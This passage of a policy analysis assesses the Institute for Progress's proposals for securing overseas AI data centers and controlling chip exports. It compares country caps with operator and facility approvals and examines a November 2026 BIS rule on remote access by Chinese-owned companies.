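| Staff | Background screening with government help | The companies' own plan | Nothing specific | Stolen weights, sabotage |
| Buildings | Government help with secure design | The companies' own plan | Defense Department building standards | Stolen weights, sabotage |
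| Checks | Simulated attacks by government agencies | BIS inspections and audits | Nothing specific | At home, stolen weights and sabotage; abroad, mainly diverted chips |
| Hardware | FIPS 140-3; screening of equipment for tampering | Fixed location, records, notice of sales | Location verification; possibly action by the host country | At home, stolen weights and sabotage; abroad, diverted chips |
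| Use of the chips | Nothing specific | Certified commercial use only | Nothing specific | Military use, surveillance |

IFP's domestic conditions are mostly meant to keep attackers out, while its foreign conditions are mostly meant to stop chips from being smuggled away. The difference makes sense as far as smuggling goes, since nobody needs to smuggle chips out of a country to use them there. But American companies may also want to run their best models abroad, and IFP lists protecting frontier model weights among the purposes of its foreign conditions.

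### Would the foreign conditions protect a leading model?

The basic conditions probably would not make a data center secure, because they require a security plan but set no minimum level of protection. A company could submit an honest and detailed plan for a site that a competent criminal gang could break into. The stricter terms are much better, but they rely heavily on FedRAMP High, which IFP considers inadequate to protect U.S. sites from the most sophisticated attackers.

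IFP also applies the stricter terms based on a country's record on smuggling and human rights, which has little to do with what a data center there holds. Under its plan, a data center in Malaysia with no valuable models could face tougher cybersecurity rules than one in a low-risk country with the weights of the world's best model. It would be better to tie the cybersecurity rules to the models a site holds and the anti-smuggling rules to the country.

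Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* lists the workload as one of four sources of risk, along with location, ownership and conditions in the host country. A location can create risks that no security plan can fix. In March 2026, DefenseScoop reported that drones had hit three Amazon data centers, probably the first publicly confirmed combat strike on a large American company's data center. One of the arguments in IFP's playbook for building in the United States is that American agencies have more power to respond to an attack there.

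### What paperwork and audits can establish

Most of the foreign conditions depend on companies telling the truth. Written promises have some value because a false statement gives BIS a reason to punish a company or cut off its supply, but they are much less useful for detecting problems.

Inspections work better for chips than for models. An inspector with a list of serial numbers can count the chips in a building and see whether any are missing. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so an inspector could find nothing missing the next day. Guo and Tomlinson criticize traditional audits more broadly for capturing a single moment even though AI systems change all the time. They want automatic logs of every point at which someone handles the data.

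Simulated attacks would provide stronger evidence because they test whether the defenses work. IFP wants American agencies to carry them out regularly at advanced sites in the United States, but leaves them out of its conditions for sites abroad. Requiring them at any foreign site that holds a leading model would improve security more than another reporting requirement. The host government might object to American hackers attacking a data center on its territory, but it could consent as part of the deal.

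IFP's exports paper also leaves a gap in customer verification. Its main text includes this among the basic measures, but the list in the appendix has only a general promise about users and uses. The records IFP specifies cover hardware, not who rents it, so they would not reveal remote access by a Chinese military supplier. BIS would need to require customer checks explicitly.

### The cost

One objection is that these conditions would burden American companies while Chinese competitors sell without them. IFP replies that the validated end user program requires "straightforward measures that responsible firms already implement", such as checking customers and documenting how they use the chips. A RAND report on protecting the research ideas behind AI models gives this some support. RAND found that the measures at its lower security levels are close to industry best practice, and that most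 leading developers might already follow them.

This is a good answer for the basic conditions, but it also means they would add little security at companies that are already careful and would mainly affect careless or dishonest ones. It doesn't work for SL-4, because IFP's case for Special Compute Zones rests on the claim that companies do not pay for that kind of protection.

IFP does not estimate what SL-4 would cost. Nevo thought full-scale SL-5 sites would take tens of billions of dollars. IFP expected the largest American cloud companies to invest $650 billion in AI in 2026, so a $30 billion program would be under 5 percent of one year's spending. Lost time may hurt a developer more than the expense, if its researchers have to work with restricted access and slower approvals while competitors do not.

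Whether this security is worth the cost depends partly on how long a stolen model would stay valuable. In its 2026 paper on the grid, IFP wrote that Chinese models and models anyone can download were on average only a few months behind the best American ones. It concluded that the main workable approach was to build strong defenses rather than try to keep dangerous hacking abilities from spreading. That weakens the case for spending tens of billions to prevent theft, since a thief might gain only a few months. The case for protecting data centers from sabotage is unaffected, and sabotage could become more damaging as the economy and the military come to depend on data centers.

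## Whether approved operators and facilities can replace country caps

The Institute for Progress (IFP) would apply its security conditions to any large data center project in the exports program, but it also cares who runs the data center. In countries that are not close allies, it wants American companies to keep the chips and rent out computing power instead of selling the chips to local buyers. President Trump's July 2025 order did not define what counted as "deployment" of American AI abroad, so IFP asked the Commerce Department to confirm that American-run cloud services would count, and ideally to give them priority.

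### Why IFP prefers cloud services

A new data center can take years to build, but a cloud company can often serve a new country from a site it already has. If the market is small, the company can serve it from a neighboring region and build locally once demand has grown. IFP cites, as a caution, a 1-gigawatt data center that Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced for Kenya in May 2024, with support from the American and Kenyan governments. Construction had reportedly not begun by September 2025, partly because too few customers wanted the computing power. American companies are well placed to serve new markets from existing sites, since by 2025 they directly operated more than a quarter of the AI data centers outside the United States.

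IFP also expects cloud customers to stay longer. A buyer of American chips pays once and can then run Chinese software on them. A cloud customer keeps paying, and a Chinese competitor has to match the hardware, platform and applications to win that customer. IFP calls this "stickiness" and counts "long-term dependence on American infrastructure" among its benefits.

The security argument matters most for replacing country caps. An operator that keeps the chips can check who its customers are, record roughly how they use the chips and cut them off. A company that sells the chips loses these abilities once the chips cross the border. The argument is strong for smuggling, because a large American cloud company, unlike a small dealer in Kuala Lumpur, has little reason to resell its chips in China and a lot to lose if it does.

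It is much weaker for remote access. IFP concedes in a footnote that Chinese users can still reach these services over a network. The footnote lists three attempts to address this: a bill called the Remote Access Security Act, a 2024 proposal to make cloud companies identify their foreign customers, and the Diffusion Rule's safeguards against unauthorized training. None was in place when IFP published the paper in March 2026. Remote access deserved more than a footnote, because an operator's power to refuse customers does little good if the operator has no duty to refuse them.

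Until November 2026, US export rules mostly did not cover cloud computing. BIS took that position in 2009 and reaffirmed it in 2014, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). But a company with a Chinese parent has needed a license to receive advanced chips since November 2023, wherever the company itself is located, according to BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). The Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese developer could therefore rent 10,000 H100s without a license, but needed one to buy them.

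Oracle, which sells cloud services, objected to the Diffusion Rule for regulating commercial cloud computing. The objection was reasonable, since the industry had developed under BIS's earlier opinions, and checking on customers is costly and intrusive. But it fits poorly with IFP's case for American-run cloud, because if the government is to favor cloud companies for their ability to turn customers away, it has to tell them which customers to refuse.

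### What foreign governments want

Many of the countries IFP hopes to win over do not want to depend on the United States. Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria have reasons to keep good relations with both Washington and Beijing. Their officials may worry about a foreign company controlling important systems, and their laws may require certain data to stay in the country.

One of IFP's two main answers is for American companies to build data centers inside the host country, which keeps the data there and puts the site under local law. Only 33 countries had any public cloud computing for AI in mid-2025, so even this would be new for most governments.

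The other is confidential computing. Ordinary encryption protects data on a disk or crossing a network, but a computer normally has to decrypt data to process them, and whoever runs the machine can then read them. With confidential computing, the data are readable only inside a protected part of the processor. Before sending any data, the customer gets a signed report from the chip identifying the software it is running, and releases the decryption key only if the report is as expected. A health ministry could analyze patient records on an American company's chips without letting the company see them.

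These measures address privacy and jurisdiction better than dependence. Even if a ministry's records were safe from the cloud company and the data center were in the ministry's own capital, the company could still switch off the service if the US government told it to. IFP counts that power as a security benefit, but a government seeking "sovereign AI" is likely to fear it.

IFP accepts that some governments would rather own the hardware, and suggests using federal loans and other financing to encourage them to use the cloud instead. The effect would be modest, because the two agencies likely to provide the money have about $305 billion for the next six years, which also has to pay for energy, transport and everything else they support. The shortage of alternatives to American chips probably gives Washington more leverage than the financing does. IFP cites estimates that China made between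 200,000 and 805,000 AI chips in 2025, while American vendors probably supplied around 11 million.

Confidential computing also makes it harder to enforce any rule about how customers use the chips. The operator still knows who is renting and how many chips they have, so it can limit the number. But it cannot see inside the protected area to tell whether a customer is forecasting sales or training a model for an army. Thousands of chips working together for weeks would strongly suggest that the customer is training a model.

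### Caps and approvals compared

The government can approve a company, so that one permission covers its data centers in many countries, or it can approve a single facility. Under the Diffusion Rule, universal status went to companies. IFP's conditions work more like facility approval, because the hardware has to stay at a location the government has agreed to.

| Test | Country cap | Company-level authorization | Facility-level authorization |
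|---|---|---|---|
| Diverted chips | Limits how many could leak, but does not show whether any have | The operator accounts for chips at all its sites | Inspectors can count the chips at a known address |
| Remote access | No effect on who rents the chips | One set of customer checks for every site | Checks at one site; a refused customer can try another |
| Total computing power abroad | Limited, if every buyer counts toward the cap | No limit unless the government adds one | No limit unless the government also restricts the number and size of sites |
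| Where frontier training happens | Keeps the largest clusters out of capped countries | No limit unless the approval restricts training or the share of chips abroad | No limit unless the permit restricts training at the site |

Suppose an American cloud company wants to build a data center with 100,000 H100s in a country capped at 50,000. If the cap applied to everyone, the company could fill only half the data center, and then nobody else in the country could import any chips under the cap. At most 50,000 legally imported chips could be diverted to China. But the cap would not help BIS notice if 5,000 went missing, or stop a Chinese company from renting the rest.

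Under the Diffusion Rule, the company could have avoided the cap by winning universal status, but only if it was very large. To stay within the 7 percent limit for one country, it would have needed at least 1.43 million H100s worldwide:

100,000 ÷ 0.07 ≈ 1,430,000

IFP's conditions have no such test. The company could install all 100,000 chips if the government accepted its plans. If 5,000 went missing, an inspector could discover it, and the operator could refuse Chinese customers if BIS required it to. Approval is therefore clearly better than the cap against smuggling, and it could be better against remote access.

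If two more companies built identical data centers, the country would have 300,000 chips, six times its cap, all in approved buildings. Any of the three companies could also train a leading model at its site, since each site would match the largest ones under construction in early 2025. IFP's conditions would not prevent either outcome.

The government could add limits to the approvals, such as a cap on the share of a company's chips located outside the United States and its allies, as in the Diffusion Rule, or a requirement to get permission for training runs above a certain size. IFP proposes neither in its exports paper, which seems consistent with the paper's aim of spreading American AI. IFP would judge the program by measures such as how fully customers use the data centers and whether they renew their contracts. To keep the largest clusters in the United States, IFP relied on its February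 2025 plan for faster construction. That may persuade companies to build there, but it does not stop them from building elsewhere as well.

This would not satisfy the senators who wanted in 2025 to keep most frontier training capacity in the United States, or the Carnegie Endowment, which wanted American cloud companies to build mostly at home.

But country caps are a poor way to limit the world total. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter, puts more than 120 countries in the capped group. At 50,000 chips each, they could together have imported 6 million H100s over three years before anyone sought operator approval. The caps would have spread computing power thinly across many countries. If the aim is to keep most of it in America, limiting the share that each company can place abroad does this more directly.

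### The Gulf agreements and the exports program

The Trump administration at first dealt with countries one at a time. In May 2025, the month it announced the end of the Diffusion Rule, it reached large AI agreements with Gulf states. Negotiators can tailor such agreements to each country and include terms on who runs the data centers, which would be hard to do in a general rule. But the agreements take a long time to negotiate. IFP notes that American officials worked intensively for a year on the Emirati agreements before the president's visit, and that the Gulf states were already wealthy and had favorable regulations. Like Carnegie, IFP doubts that the government could repeat this in dozens of markets.

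The exports program was supposed to reach more countries, but it started late. Commerce was due to ask companies for proposals by October 21, 2025, and was months behind when IFP published its paper in March 2026. IFP advised concentrating at first on a few large markets, such as Brazil and Indonesia, and adding some smaller ones, such as Thailand and the Philippines. It advised against spending scarce federal money on the Gulf, where American companies were already investing heavily.

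IFP would leave small exports almost unrestricted, perhaps up to a set number of chips per buyer each year. It does not give the number or explain how this would avoid the shell-company problem it found in the Diffusion Rule's small-order exception. The stricter terms it suggests for smuggling hotspots might help, but only if they also applied to small orders.

### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) addressed remote access in the rule that formally ended most of the Diffusion Rule. Unusually, the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the writing to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council.

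Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to any overseas data center if they know it will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12 million TPP, which is about 760 H100s. In the hypothetical data center with 100,000 chips, renting even 1 percent of them to a Chinese developer would exceed that threshold.

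The requirement still applies after the chips are sold. If a data center buys chips for other customers and later starts renting a significant amount to a Chinese company, its owner or operator needs a license. Data centers that already had such customers have until February 17, 2027, to get one. Operators also have to investigate who owns their customers, directly or indirectly. BIS will consider applications case by case, so the rule does not ban these rentals outright.

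This does far more about remote access than either the country caps or the conditions in IFP's appendix, but it leaves some gaps:

- The threshold applies to one data center or to several that share work over a network. A developer that rented 700 chips from each of ten unconnected companies might stay below it, though it would find it hard to train one large model on them.
- The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops. The same chips can train other models, so an operator has to know what its customer is computing, and confidential computing could hide that.
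- It covers exports and transfers to data centers overseas. It does not appear to reach a Chinese company that rents chips in Ohio, since nobody has exported them.

BIS regulates data centers by who their customers are, and it set no limit on total computing power abroad or on where American companies train their models. Exporters no longer need a license to ship chips to most countries unless the chips will serve restricted customers. The older license requirements for places such as the Middle East and Central Asia remain.

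### A test of IFP's claim about early safeguards

The rule requires a license for five countries because of smuggling, and IFP had suggested three of them (Brazil, Indonesia and Thailand) among the places to start the exports program. IFP had also warned that some of the program's markets might face new controls, and gave this as one reason to adopt security measures early. Some did face new controls within nine months of the paper's publication. Commerce issued the rule without first asking for public comment, so companies had little time to prepare, as Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*.

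The rule follows IFP's advice about safeguards less closely, because a company's nationality matters more under the rule than its security. American companies are exempt from the five-country license if they file reports. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly. An American company that filed them would be exempt even if it had ignored all of IFP's conditions, while a Brazilian company that had met them all would need a license, although its records and security plans might help it get one.

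Early safeguards would still have reduced a company's paperwork, but they would not have protected it from the new control. A company that already tracked its chips would find the reports easy, and one that knew its customers could respond faster to the remote-access rule.

IFP's preference for American-run cloud is better reflected in the current rules. In those five countries, an American cloud company can now import chips for its own data center without a license, while a local company must apply for one to buy the same chips. The rule pushes customers toward renting from American companies, whether or not BIS had IFP's argument in mind.

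Nationality is easy for an understaffed bureau to check and is a reasonable guide to the risk of smuggling, but it is a poor guide to the risk of theft. An American data center in Malaysia could store a leading model's weights with weak security and only have to file reports with BIS. BIS could fix this by also attaching security conditions to the exemption.

BIS may also have abolished the program that IFP used as its model. Gayed writes at one point that the November rule removed the validated end user framework for data centers, and at another that it removed only the framework's caps. If the whole program is gone, BIS would need a new way to approve operators before it could adopt IFP's conditions. IFP's offer of faster licensing for companies that accept its conditions has lost much of its value, since it doesn't help companies that need no license. It could still appeal to foreign operators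 in the five listed countries and to buyers in the Gulf.
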